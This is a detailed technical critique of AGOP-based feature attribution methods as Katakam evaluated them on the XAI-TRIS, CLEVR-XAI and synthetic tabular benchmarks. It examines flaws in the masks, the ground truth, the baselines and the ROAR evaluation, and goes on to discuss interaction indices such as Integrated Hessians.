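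*RISE* (2018) proposed two measures, deletion and insertion, that do not use the mask. Deletion removes pixels in order of decreasing attribution and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A good map makes the probability drop quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. In both tests, the network receives partly erased images unlike its training images, which can make its predictions unreliable.

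The pointing game, deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the scores, but the other two measures also depend on their proportions. For example, suppose the four mask pixels of an 8 by 8 image score 1, half of the other pixels score 0.3 and the rest score 0.1. If the cutoff is the mean score, 0.25, the map marks 34 pixels and has an IoU of 4/34 ≈ 0.12. Squaring every score keeps the pixels in the same order but lowers the mean to 0.11 and the 0.3 scores to 0.09, so the map now marks only the mask and has an IoU of 1.

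### The four XAI-TRIS tasks

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, placed tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks, on noisy backgrounds. Their main experiments use images of 64 by 64 pixels, but they designed the benchmark around images of 8 by 8 pixels, in which each shape covers four pixels. Katakam used the small version. It has four tasks:

- **Linear.** Each image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, and the network has to tell which. The image is $\alpha a + (1 - \alpha)\eta$, where $a$ is the shape, $\eta$ is noise and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shape.
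- **Multiplicative.** The shapes and their positions are the same, but the shape weakens the noise instead of adding brightness. The image is $(1 - \alpha a)\,\eta$, with each pixel multiplied separately.
- **Moving shapes.** A T or an L appears at a random position, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR.** Every image contains both shapes in fixed positions, and each shape is either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign.

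The network has only 234 parameters: 20 in the first of its four convolutional layers, 68 in each of the other three, and 10 in the output layer. Its accuracy with white-noise backgrounds was 80% to 94%, depending on the task. The table gives the mIoU of the main methods on these tasks and on CLEVR-XAI.

| Task | Random | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | AGOP-Weighted | AGOP-Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
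| Linear | 0.059 | 0.218 | 0.181 | 0.314 | 0.235 |
| Multiplicative | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.165 | 0.204 | 0.337 |
| Moving shapes | 0.061 | 0.540 | 0.242 | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| XOR | −0.008 | −0.142 | −0.025 | −0.080 | −0.062 |
| CLEVR-XAI | 0.130 | 0.109 | 0.179 | 0.129 | 0.149 |

### Which pixels the masks contain

Katakam's masks for the first two tasks seem to contain only the shape that is present in the image. Clark and colleagues prescribe masks that cover the positions of both shapes in every image, because the absence of a T at the top left is as informative as the presence of an L at the bottom right. Such a mask has eight pixels, so random scores should put 12.5% of the attribution inside it. In Katakam's tables, random scores put only 6.2% and 6.3% inside the masks, which is about the share expected for the four pixels of one shape.

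This choice puts AGOP-Global at a disadvantage because its map is the same for every image, while the mask changes with the class. A map that marks both positions perfectly has an IoU of only 4/8 = 0.5, and no other fixed map can do better on average if the classes are equally common. The pointing game also has a limit of about 0.5, because the map's peak can lie in only one of the two shapes. AGOP-Global scored 0.491 on the linear task and 0.506 on the multiplicative one, so its peak must have been in one of the shapes on both tasks.

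The attribution shares also understate AGOP-Global's performance. Each image's mask covers only one of the two shapes, so the average share inside the mask is half of the map's total share on both shapes. AGOP-Global's shares were 0.308 and 0.331, so it put about 62% and 66% of its attribution on the eight informative pixels.

### Shapes in a fixed position

On the linear task, AGOP-Weighted reached an mIoU of 0.314, 44% higher than the 0.218 of Integrated Gradients. Since the shapes don't move, the weights can suppress gradient noise in the background, as intended. AGOP-Weighted also placed a larger share of its attribution inside the mask, 0.456 compared with 0.300 for the absolute gradient.

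However, the gain appears only in the two measures that depend on proportions. AGOP-Weighted scored 0.642 in the pointing game, slightly below the absolute gradient (0.667) and Integrated Gradients (0.697). Its deletion and insertion scores nearly matched theirs. With fixed shapes, the weights act much like squaring the gradient, which can raise the mIoU without improving the ranking. Comparing AGOP-Weighted with the squared gradient would show how much of the gain comes from the training data and how much from higher contrast.

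AGOP's advantage is largest on the multiplicative task, where AGOP-Global scored 0.337 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.048, slightly below random. Katakam attributes the low score to noisy gradients along the path from the baseline. The masks suggest a simpler explanation, which a two-pixel model can illustrate. Suppose the T appears at pixel $u$ and the L at pixel $v$, and each shape reduces the noise at its pixel to 30%. A network could recognise the T with the score $f = v^2 - u^2$, since $u$ is usually smaller than $v$ when the T is present.

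In an image of a T where the noise is 1 at both pixels, $u = 0.3$ and $v = 1$. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $u$ a score of −0.09 and $v$ a score of 1. These correctly add up to the output, 0.91, but 92% of the absolute attribution is on $v$, where the L is missing. With a mask that contains only the T, that 92% is scored as an error, whereas with the mask of Clark and colleagues, all the attribution would be scored as correct.

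AGOP-Global doesn't have this problem. With standard normal noise and equally common classes, both pixels have a mean squared derivative of 2.18, so half of the attribution falls inside the mask for every image.

In this example the absolute gradient gives $u$ 23% of the attribution, more than Integrated Gradients but less than AGOP-Global. The published shares follow the same order, with 0.062 for Integrated Gradients, 0.167 for the absolute gradient and 0.331 for AGOP-Global. The sevenfold advantage over Integrated Gradients may therefore come largely from the choice of mask. Rescoring the same maps with the eight-pixel mask would show whether it does, and would probably raise the scores of both methods.

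### Moving shapes

When the shapes move, the ranking reverses. Integrated Gradients had an mIoU of 0.540, put 78% of its attribution on the shape, and succeeded in the pointing game on 97% of images. AGOP-Global scored an mIoU of 0.080, barely above the 0.0625 for a map that marks the entire image. AGOP-Weighted scored 0.233, about the same as the absolute gradient's 0.225, as expected when $\text{diag}(M)$ is nearly uniform.

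The success of Integrated Gradients doesn't mean that it describes the network well. Clark and colleagues had to make the shapes very conspicuous before the networks could learn this task, with $\alpha = 0.65$ compared with 0.18 in the linear task. They therefore warn that the results should be taken "with a pinch of salt". A method that multiplies by the pixel values will highlight a bright shape even if the gradient contributes little. In their tests on the small images, a Laplace filter, which detects edges and ignores the network, outperformed the attribution methods on this task. Katakam's only baseline is random scores. Adding an edge filter and the image itself as baselines would show how much of the 0.540 comes from the network.

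### The XOR results

A more serious problem is that Katakam reports negative mIoU on XOR for nearly every method, and explains that the background receives more attribution than the shapes. But an intersection and a union are both counts of pixels, so their ratio can't be negative, and even a map that misses the mask completely scores zero.

A likely cause is that the masks kept the signs of the shapes. Clark and colleagues define the XOR patterns with +1 for pixels in an added shape and −1 for pixels in a subtracted one. Code that uses such a pattern as a mask without taking absolute values would count the subtracted shape's pixels negatively.

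The published numbers fit this explanation well. Both shapes are present in every image, so random scores should put 12.5% of their attribution on the shapes, but the reported share is 0.1%. With signed masks the expected share is zero, because the two signs are equally common. The mIoU also fits. Suppose a map marks 32 pixels, including two from each shape, and the code computes the union as the number of marked pixels plus the sum of the mask minus the intersection. The score is then 4/36 if both shapes are positive, −4/28 if both are negative, and 0 if their signs differ. The average over the four equally common cases is −0.008, the value reported for random scores.

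If the masks are signed, the mIoU and attribution shares for this task are of little use for judging which method is best. Any fixed map would have an expected share of zero, however good it is, and AGOP-Global's share was 0.002. Integrated Gradients had a share of −0.158, which would mean it put at least 15.8% of its attribution on the shapes, more than the 12.5% expected by chance.

Katakam also argues that gradients cancel on average in this task, "defeating all first-order methods", and concludes that XOR requires second derivatives. Signed gradients do cancel when averaged over the dataset, but none of the tested methods averages them that way. The diagonal entries of the AGOP matrix are averages of squared gradient components, which can't cancel.

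AGOP-Global had the best pointing-game, deletion and insertion scores of all methods on the XOR task. Its pointing-game score was 0.497, compared with 0.349 for AGOP-Weighted and 0.208 for the absolute gradient. A fixed peak inside one of the shapes would score about 0.5 with signed masks, because that shape is positive in half of the images. So $\text{diag}(M)$ probably located the relevant pixels. A measure of interactions, such as second derivatives, is needed only to show that the two shapes matter jointly.

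### The correlated backgrounds

Each XAI-TRIS task also has a second type of background. The benchmark's public code, *xai tris*, labels the two types "uncorrelated" and "correlated". Katakam describes the correlated background as spurious and class-specific, and reports an accuracy of about 50% on it, no better than guessing. The attributions were also close to random.

In the work of Clark and colleagues, by contrast, the correlated background is noise smoothed with a Gaussian filter, which gives neighbouring pixels similar values. The background is the same for both classes. The smoothing turns background pixels into suppressor variables, which help the network subtract the noise from the shape. Their small convolutional network reached accuracies between 86% and 99.5% on these tasks.

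Katakam's networks may have needed more training. Katakam trained them for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, whereas Clark and colleagues trained theirs for 500 epochs, at a rate of 0.004 on all tasks except the one with moving shapes. The shapes are also much fainter on correlated backgrounds, with $\alpha = 0.0125$ in the linear task.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) still uses XAI-TRIS to test whether attribution methods mark suppressors. AGOP maps would probably mark them, but Katakam's experiments can't show this because networks with chance-level accuracy have not learned to use the suppressors.

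### CLEVR-XAI

Arras, Osman and Samek introduced the second benchmark in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Its 10,000 images show three to ten objects at random positions on a plain grey surface. In the original task, a network receives an image and a question, such as what the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and a good attribution should highlight the object the question is about.

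Katakam changed the task so that an ordinary image classifier, which sees only the image and not the question, could learn it. In the original task, the same scene can have the answer "metal" or "rubber" depending on which object the question is about, and a classifier was right only about 58% of the time. Katakam kept only the scenes in which at least 60% of the objects are made of the same material, and asked which material is more common. This left 4,952 images. ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, reached 91.5% accuracy on the validation images after further training. The masks contain all the objects in a scene, about 16% of the pixels, because the network has to compare the objects.

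Katakam reports that AGOP-Weighted and AGOP-Global exceeded the mIoU of Integrated Gradients by 18% and 37%. These percentages are correct, but Integrated Gradients scored 0.109, which is lower than the 0.130 for random attributions. AGOP-Weighted scored 0.129, about the same as random. AGOP-Global scored 0.149, but a map that marks every pixel would score higher, because its IoU equals the fraction of the image that the mask covers. That fraction is 0.162 by Katakam's figure, or 0.154 if estimated from the share of random attribution that fell inside the mask. Only SmoothGrad, at 0.179, scored higher than such a map would.

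The number of marked pixels could explain the differences among the other methods. If a map marks a fraction $q$ of the pixels at random and the mask covers a fraction $p$, the expected IoU is roughly

$$\frac{qp}{q + p - qp}.$$

With $p = 0.154$, marking 27% of the pixels at random gives a score of 0.109, marking 44% gives 0.129, and marking 82% gives 0.149. Integrated Gradients, AGOP-Weighted and AGOP-Global, respectively, have these same scores. Their attribution shares of 0.151, 0.166 and 0.165 are also close to the 0.154 that random scores give.

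In the pointing game, AGOP-Global scored 0.000, meaning its brightest pixel did not fall on an object in any of the 500 test images. This undermines Katakam's explanation for its higher mIoU, which is that objects of the dominant material tend to occupy similar regions across images. If the map peaked in a region that objects often occupy, the peak should have landed on an object at least sometimes. The benchmark also places objects at random, so there is no reason to expect objects of one material to occupy similar regions.

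AGOP-Weighted scored 0.204 in the pointing game, compared with 0.282 for the absolute gradient and 0.158 for random scores. With 500 images, the standard error of each score is about 0.02, so the weights probably made the peak less accurate. Deletion and insertion don't distinguish the methods here. Random scores, the absolute gradient and Integrated Gradients all get 0.479 on deletion and 0.503 on insertion, and AGOP-Weighted gets 0.480 and 0.504.

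The original benchmark study obtained far higher attribution shares with the same kind of mask:

| Method | Share on objects, original study | Share on objects, Katakam |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.97 | 0.151 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.73 | 0.169 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.66 | 0.162 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.151 |

Several differences could contribute to this gap. Arras and colleagues explained a network that answers questions, and chose the version of each method that scored best. Adding up the squared scores of the colour channels, which increases contrast, usually gave the best attribution share. For Integrated Gradients, they used the average colour as the baseline. In their tests, a black baseline, which Katakam used, lowered the method's share on the target object from 0.71 to 0.27. In Katakam's network, feature leakage may also have spread the gradients over places where other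 images have objects.

Every method in Katakam's CLEVR-XAI test put close to a random share of its attribution on the objects. Because even the established methods barely beat random scores, the test can't show that AGOP improves on them. The test is worth repeating with the average-colour baseline and the original network.

### Grad-CAM at low resolution

Grad-CAM scored 0.000 in the pointing game on three of the four XAI-TRIS tasks, and 0.002 on CLEVR-XAI. Katakam attributes these scores to the low resolution of its maps. The last convolutional layer has a 3 by 3 grid in the small network and only a 2 by 2 grid in ResNet-18, because the input images were 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarging a 2 by 2 grid to the size of the image by linear interpolation always puts the peak towards one of the corners, where scenes rarely have objects.

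Katakam advises against using Grad-CAM when its grid is coarser than the mask, but rightly adds that this is not a general failure, since networks for images of 224 by 224 pixels have larger grids. Results from Arras and colleagues are consistent with this. For a target object of n pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fell on the object. Grad-CAM's share was 17% overall but 55% for objects larger than 1,000 pixels.

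On the linear task, Grad-CAM had an mIoU of 0.113, almost twice the random score, and the best deletion and insertion scores of any method. Katakam's statement that it "completely fails" on this task is therefore an exaggeration. The results also show how much a method's apparent quality can depend on the measure used.

### Training time and repeated runs

The AGOP maps that Katakam saved during training on XAI-TRIS kept improving after accuracy levelled off. For CLEVR-XAI, Katakam used the checkpoint with the best accuracy, which may not have the best map if this pattern holds more widely.

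The running totals could explain part of the improvement, especially if the gradients grow. A network often becomes more confident after its accuracy levels off, which makes its gradients larger. If the gradients double, each later image adds four times as much to the totals. Computing $\text{diag}(M)$ separately with the fixed weights from epochs 85 and 100 would show whether the network itself had changed.

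The image study gives one number for each method and task, without error bars or repeated training runs. Some of the numbers are clearly noisy. Random scores should hit a four-pixel mask 6.25% of the time in the pointing game, but the reported rates are 9.3% on the linear task and 5.2% with moving shapes. The larger gaps, such as 0.540 against 0.080, are unlikely to be due to sampling, but they could still depend on the particular network, especially one with 234 parameters. Clark and colleagues, who used 25 datasets for each of the small tasks, found that networks with similar accuracy can have very different explanations. Katakam's tabular study is stronger in this respect because it repeats every experiment with four random seeds and reports the standard deviations.

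## Using the whole matrix on tabular data

A table with 20 or even 100 columns has an AGOP matrix small enough to store and use in full. In the tabular paper, Katakam uses it to filter the gradient before computing input times gradient, hence the name AGOP-IxG. The method has five steps:

1. Compute $M$ from the training rows, using the logit of the predicted class.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $M$ and keep those whose eigenvalues exceed 1% of the largest. Call the matrix rebuilt from these eigenvectors $M_K$, where $K$ is their number.
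3. For the row to explain, compute the gradient $g$ of the predicted logit and multiply it by $M_K$.
4. Multiply each component of the result by the feature's value minus its training mean $\bar{x}_j$.
5. Take absolute values and divide by their sum, so that the scores add up to 1.

In symbols,

$$e_j = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\,(g M_K)_j, \qquad r_j = \frac{|e_j|}{\sum_k |e_k|}.$$

Writing out the product without truncation shows what the filter does:

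$$g M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (g \cdot g_i)\, g_i.$$

The filtered gradient is a weighted sum of the training gradients, with the largest weights on those most similar to $g$. Noise specific to one row has little effect on this sum.

AGOP-Weighted multiplies each partial derivative by its own factor, so a feature's score doesn't depend on the other derivatives. Multiplying the gradient by the full matrix mixes them. For example, the matrix for $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. At (1, −1), the gradient is (1, 0), and multiplying it by the matrix gives (1/2, 1/4). If both features have mean zero, $x_2$ then gets a third of the attribution, even though small changes in $x_2$ don't affect the output at this input.

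Mixing can also be an advantage. For the linear model $5x_1 + x_2$, every gradient is (5, 1), and the filter only multiplies it by 26. AGOP-IxG therefore keeps the correct ratio of 5 to 1, which AGOP-Weighted exaggerates to 25 to 1.

Katakam suggests attaching the scores to credit refusals as reason codes, but step 5 discards the signs, so a feature with a high score may have counted in the applicant's favour. Keeping the sign of $e_j$ would not fully solve this, because the filter can reverse it. For example, the matrix above turns a gradient of (1, −0.4) into (0.4, 0.05), which changes the second feature's sign. AGOP-IxG also gives a score of zero to any feature at its training mean, and unlike plain input times gradient, it depends on the features' units.

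### What truncation removes

Truncation can remove a feature that is decisive for a few rows, because it drops directions with small eigenvalues on the assumption that they contain mostly noise. In the earlier example, feature A has a derivative of 1 on every input and feature B has a derivative of 1 on one input in 1,000. The eigenvalue for B's direction is about 0.001, which is below the 1% threshold, so truncation drops it. On the rare input where both derivatives are 1, B's derivative after truncation is about 0.1% of A's, compared with about 3% under AGOP-Weighted.

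Katakam's three synthetic tasks each had 20 features. The filter kept 2 directions in the linear task, 12 in the sparse nonlinear task and 19 in the interaction task. Katakam calls the low attribution to noise features the "empirical signature" of truncation. That could be true for the linear task, but in the interaction task truncation removed only one of the 20 directions. Any improvement there must come almost entirely from the filter's other effect, which is to multiply the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue.

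### A three-class example

This rescaling favours directions that matter for common classes. Consider a linear classifier with two features and three classes, whose logits have gradients of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_a = (1, 0), \qquad w_b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_c = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If the model predicts the three classes equally often, $M$ is half the identity matrix. Then $gM = g/2$, and after normalisation AGOP-IxG is the same as input times gradient.

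Now suppose the model predicts class $a$ for 80% of inputs and the others for 10% each. For an input of class $b$, the filtered gradient is

$$w_b M = 0.8\,(w_b \cdot w_a)\,w_a + 0.1\,(w_b \cdot w_b)\,w_b + 0.1\,(w_b \cdot w_c)\,w_c = -0.35\,w_a + 0.15\,w_b.$$

The dot products between different classes are −1/2, and the last step uses $w_c = -w_a - w_b$. The explanation of a class-$b$ prediction now depends more than twice as much on class $a$'s gradient as on class $b$'s.

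The change can reverse the ranking of the features. At the input (−1, 1), with both means zero, the logits are −1 for $a$, 1.37 for $b$ and −0.37 for $c$. Input times gradient gives 37% of the attribution to $x_1$ and 63% to $x_2$, while AGOP-IxG gives 77% to $x_1$ and 23% to $x_2$. However, $c$ has the second-highest logit, and the difference between the logits of $b$ and $c$ depends only on $x_2$.

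Truncation makes this worse when the rare classes $b$ and $c$ each account for less than about 0.66% of predictions, because the eigenvalue for the $x_2$ direction then falls below the threshold. The filter removes $x_2$ completely, so explanations for $b$ and $c$ include only $x_1$.

Averaging the matrices of the three classes with equal weights would restore $gM = g/2$ in this example. The problem is smaller with two classes, because their centred logits have opposite gradients and therefore the same outer product.

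### The synthetic benchmark

Katakam tested AGOP-IxG on artificial tables with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. A rule computes a score for each class from the first five or six features, and the label is the class with the highest score after the addition of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The remaining features are pure noise. The class scores are:

- **Linear:** three weighted sums of $x_0$ to $x_4$, with random weights.
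- **Sparse nonlinear:** $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$, $\;x_2 x_3 + x_4\;$ and $\;\cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3^2$.
- **Interaction:** $x_0 x_1 + x_2$, $\;x_3 x_4 + x_5\;$ and $\;x_0 x_3 + x_1 x_4$.

For each task and each of four random seeds, Katakam trained a fully connected network and compared each method's attributions with "true" ones computed from the rule. Spearman's rank correlation compares the method's ranking of all 20 features with the true ranking and equals 1 if they match. Top-$k$ precision is the overlap between the method's $k$ highest-ranked features and the true ones, where $k$ is 5 or 6. Noise mass is the share of attribution on the noise features, so lower is better.

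| Task | Measure | AGOP-IxG | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Rank correlation | 0.707 | 0.521 | 0.559 | 0.642 | 0.696 |
| | Top-k precision | 0.895 | 0.643 | 0.685 | 0.801 | 0.915 |
| | Noise mass | 0.066 | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.160 | 0.172 |
| Sparse nonlinear | Rank correlation | 0.516 | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.511 | 0.358 |
| | Top-k precision | 0.514 | 0.440 | 0.441 | 0.515 | 0.423 |
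| | Noise mass | 0.244 | 0.461 | 0.453 | 0.409 | 0.619 |
| Interaction | Rank correlation | 0.534 | 0.431 | 0.432 | 0.466 | 0.230 |
| | Top-k precision | 0.521 | 0.467 | 0.463 | 0.478 | 0.367 |
| | Noise mass | 0.402 | 0.536 | 0.526 | 0.496 | 0.629 |

AGOP-IxG had the best rank correlation and noise mass on all three tasks. The clearest result is its lead over input times gradient, the same method without the filter. That lead is several times the standard deviation between seeds on every task. Its leads over LIME on the linear task (0.707 against 0.696) and over SHAP on the sparse task (0.516 against 0.511) are too small to mean much.

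The correlations look mediocre partly because no method could reach 1. In the linear task, 15 features have a true score of zero, but a method usually gives them 15 different scores. Even a method that ranks the five informative features perfectly then gets a correlation of only 0.76. In the other tasks, each class score uses just two to four features, so the maximum is lower. Depending on the class, it is 0.52 to 0.62 in the sparse task and 0.62 to 0.70 in the interaction task.

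Top-k precision has a related fault in the nonlinear tasks. If $k$ is 5 but only two features have a non-zero true score, the software fills the other three places in the "true" top five with zero-score features, depending on how it breaks ties. Even a perfect method is therefore guaranteed only 2 matches out of 5.

AGOP-IxG took 0.02 to 0.095 seconds to explain about 1,000 rows, compared with 2 seconds for Integrated Gradients, 15 for LIME and 33 for SHAP. Katakam estimates that explaining a million decisions a day would take under two minutes of computing with AGOP-IxG and about nine hours with SHAP. AGOP-IxG is fast because it needs only one gradient per row. Plain input times gradient shares this advantage and took 0.01 seconds.

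### The choice of ground truth

The comparison with SHAP is less informative than the one with input times gradient, because Katakam's ground truth is itself input times gradient, applied to the rule. In the linear task, the true score of feature $j$ for class $c$ is proportional to

$$|W_{cj}\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)|,$$

where $W_{cj}$ is the feature's weight. The nonlinear tasks use the rule's numerical derivatives in place of the weights.

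SHAP measures something different, so the benchmark can penalize it even when its values are correct. Suppose the class score is $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$, the features are standard normal, and $x_0$ and $x_1$ are both 1. Input times gradient gives 0.54 to $x_0$ and 2 to $x_1$. Exact Shapley values are the differences between each term and its average over the data. Since $x_1^2$ equals its average of 1, they give 0.84 to $x_0$ and 0 to $x_1$, a ranking the benchmark would mark as wrong.

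The logit-shift problem also affects the ground truth. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all three scores by the same amount, so the labels stay the same, with or without the random noise, but the "true" attribution changes. Suppose two features are both one unit above their means and the winning class has weights (2, 1). The first feature then has two thirds of the true attribution. Adding (−1, 1) to every class's weights changes the winning class's weights to (1, 2), which reduces the first feature's share to one third. A network trained on these labels would be identical in both cases, and so would its explanations, but the benchmark would compare them with different true attributions.

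*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a shift misleads attribution methods. In one of its hand-made networks, some features add the same amount to every logit, and an attribution method scores lower if it gives these features nonzero attribution.

The network in the linear task may have learned different weights from those in the rule. If its three class gradients were linearly independent, $M$ would have three non-zero eigenvalues, but only two exceeded the threshold. We would expect this if the network's logits were roughly centred, because the class gradients would then nearly sum to zero, and three vectors that sum to zero span at most two dimensions. Subtracting the average class weights from $W$ before computing the ground truth would remove the ambiguity without retraining.

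### Does the network use the noise features?

The noise-mass results don't have the logit-shift problem as long as the added vector involves only the informative features, but they assume that attribution to a noise feature is a mistake. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes between a ground truth for the process that generated the data and one for the model's behaviour. A feature can be irrelevant to the process that generated the data and still affect the model's behaviour.

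Katakam's networks probably respond to the noise features. The networks fitted 100% of the training labels, including those that random noise had changed, but correctly predicted only 84% to 92% of the test labels. No rule based on the informative features alone predicts the random changes, so the networks must have memorised them, and the noise features may have helped. Katakam instead takes the perfect training score as evidence that the remaining test error is irreducible.

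The eigenvalues also show that the network's output is sensitive to changes in the noise features. If the network used only the six informative features of the interaction task, its AGOP would have at most six non-zero eigenvalues, but 19 exceeded the 1% threshold. In the sparse task, the limit would be five, and 12 exceeded the threshold.

So the 53.6% of attribution that plain input times gradient puts on noise features may accurately reflect how the network uses them. AGOP-IxG puts 40.2% there, which is closer to the rule behind the data and therefore useful to someone studying the data. But an auditor checking whether the network has memorised noise might be worse off with the AGOP filter. Shuffling the noise features between test rows and measuring how much the predicted logit changes would show how much the network relies on them.

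Katakam partly acknowledges this problem. The benchmark excludes misclassified rows, about 8% to 16% of the test set, because the model may have used different features to reach a wrong answer. Katakam says that attribution to noise features may be correct in those cases, but the same could be true of rows the network classified correctly.

Other benchmarks handle the mismatch between rule and model differently. Lee and colleagues build networks by hand, so they know exactly how each one works. On a simple weighted sum, input times gradient had no error with the hand-built network and a small error with a trained network, which had not learned the weights perfectly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead take the ground truth from the trained model. They lower one feature by a hundredth of its range and record the change in the model's output. This measures the model's behaviour, but with such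 a small step it closely approximates the partial derivative, so it favours gradient methods.

These benchmarks also weaken Katakam's claim to fill a gap in synthetic tests for tabular data, as does XAI-Bench, which Liu, Khandagale and colleagues introduced in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021).

The benchmark also lacks a comparison with AGOP-Weighted or any other diagonal filter. Each noise feature has its own column, so a diagonal filter could reduce the noise mass too. The full matrix could do better only by cleaning up the gradient among the informative features. Another useful control would be to replace $g$ with the average training gradient of the predicted class. In a linear task, that average removes noise without favouring the common classes.

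### Remove and retrain

Real tabular datasets have no known rule to compare with, so Katakam evaluated the attributions using ROAR (remove and retrain), the test that favoured SmoothGrad-Squared on images.

Without retraining, a network can fail on altered inputs merely because they differ from its training data. Hooker and colleagues showed this with 16 artificial features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the order were good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features. On ImageNet, replacing 90% of the pixels at random cut accuracy to 0.5% without retraining, and by far less with retraining.

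The original test removes different pixels from each image. Katakam's version averages the attributions over all training rows and then removes the same columns from every row, replacing them with their training means. It removes 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the columns and computes the area under the accuracy curve. Dividing this area by 0.5 gives the average accuracy over the removal range. A lower average means that the columns the method picked were more useful.

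| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| Input times gradient | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| LIME | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| SHAP | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| AGOP-IxG | 80.1% | 75.7% |
| No features removed | 81.5% | 77.4% |

AGOP-IxG came last on Adult and third on Credit. The gaps are small, but on Adult the difference of 1.3 percentage points from Integrated Gradients is almost seven times its standard error over the four seeds, so it is unlikely to be chance. Katakam says this is because AGOP-IxG is designed for single predictions, not for a global ranking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other four methods also score single predictions, and Katakam averaged their scores in the same way.

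The paper concludes from the near-tie that all five methods identify "comparably important features". The experiment can't establish this because it lacks the random ranking that the original test used as a control.

The Credit results have a more basic problem, because always predicting the larger class would beat the original network's 77.4% accuracy and every average in the Credit column. OpenML's *dataset_default_of_credit_card_clients* (2024) lists 23,364 of 30,000 rows in that class, or 77.9%. A larger fall in accuracy may just mean that the retrained network overfitted more. A measure that uses the predicted probabilities would be more informative than accuracy here.

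For four of the five rankings, accuracy on Adult rose slightly above its starting value when Katakam removed the top-ranked 5% to 10% of columns. Katakam attributes this to redundancy, which is plausible because the yes-or-no columns that encode one categorical feature always add up to 1, so the network can work out any missing column from the rest. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) reports the same effect in simulated data with correlated features, where accuracy did not change in the first three rounds even though each removed the most informative feature. Removing columns may also have reduced overfitting on Adult.

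Near-ties between attribution methods may be common when ROAR is used on tabular data. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) used ROAR to compare SHAP with Integrated Gradients, and the curves were almost straight lines from the loss with all features to the loss with none.

Even a good ROAR score would be weak evidence about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps with a Gaussian filter, which cannot add information about the network. Yet the blurred maps scored better than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons. In their proof, the label equals the first of two features, so a fixed ranking that always removes the first feature gets the best possible score, whichever features the explained model uses. ROAR thus rewards finding columns that are informative about the label, much as the noise-mass measure rewards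 agreement with the rule behind the data.

### Methods that score interactions

AGOP-IxG gives one score per feature, and the benchmark checks only those scores, so its lead on the interaction task doesn't mean that it detects interactions. Even the full matrix $M$ can be the same for a model with an interaction and one without, as the four-feature example showed.

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) proposed in *Explaining Explanations*, does give scores to pairs. The Integrated Gradients score of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to that function and find how much feature $j$ contributes to it. For two different features with baseline $x'$, the result is

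$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \alpha\beta \, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} \, d\alpha \, d\beta.$$

The scores of all pairs, plus a score $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each feature alone, add up to the change in the output.

This method gives different scores to the two models that have the same AGOP. With a baseline of zero and an input where every feature is 1, the score $\Gamma_{23}$ is 1/4 for $2x_1 + x_2 x_3$ and 0 for $2x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_3^2/2$. The method needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, but Janizek and colleagues provide a way to handle such networks.

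In the first model, $\Gamma_{23}$ and $\Gamma_{32}$ together account for only half of the product $x_2 x_3$. The other half goes to $x_2$ and $x_3$ as individual effects, although neither has any effect without the other when the baseline is zero. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) criticises Integrated Hessians for this leakage. The Shapley–Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to groups of features, would give the whole product to the pair.

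Interaction indices of this kind require much more computation. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the direct formula for one of them, the Faithful Shapley Interaction, requires evaluating the model on every subset of the features, about a million subsets per prediction for 20 features, and proposes a faster algorithm. A pair's score can also be ambiguous. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), a negative interaction may mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off, and Shapley-based indices don't show which.
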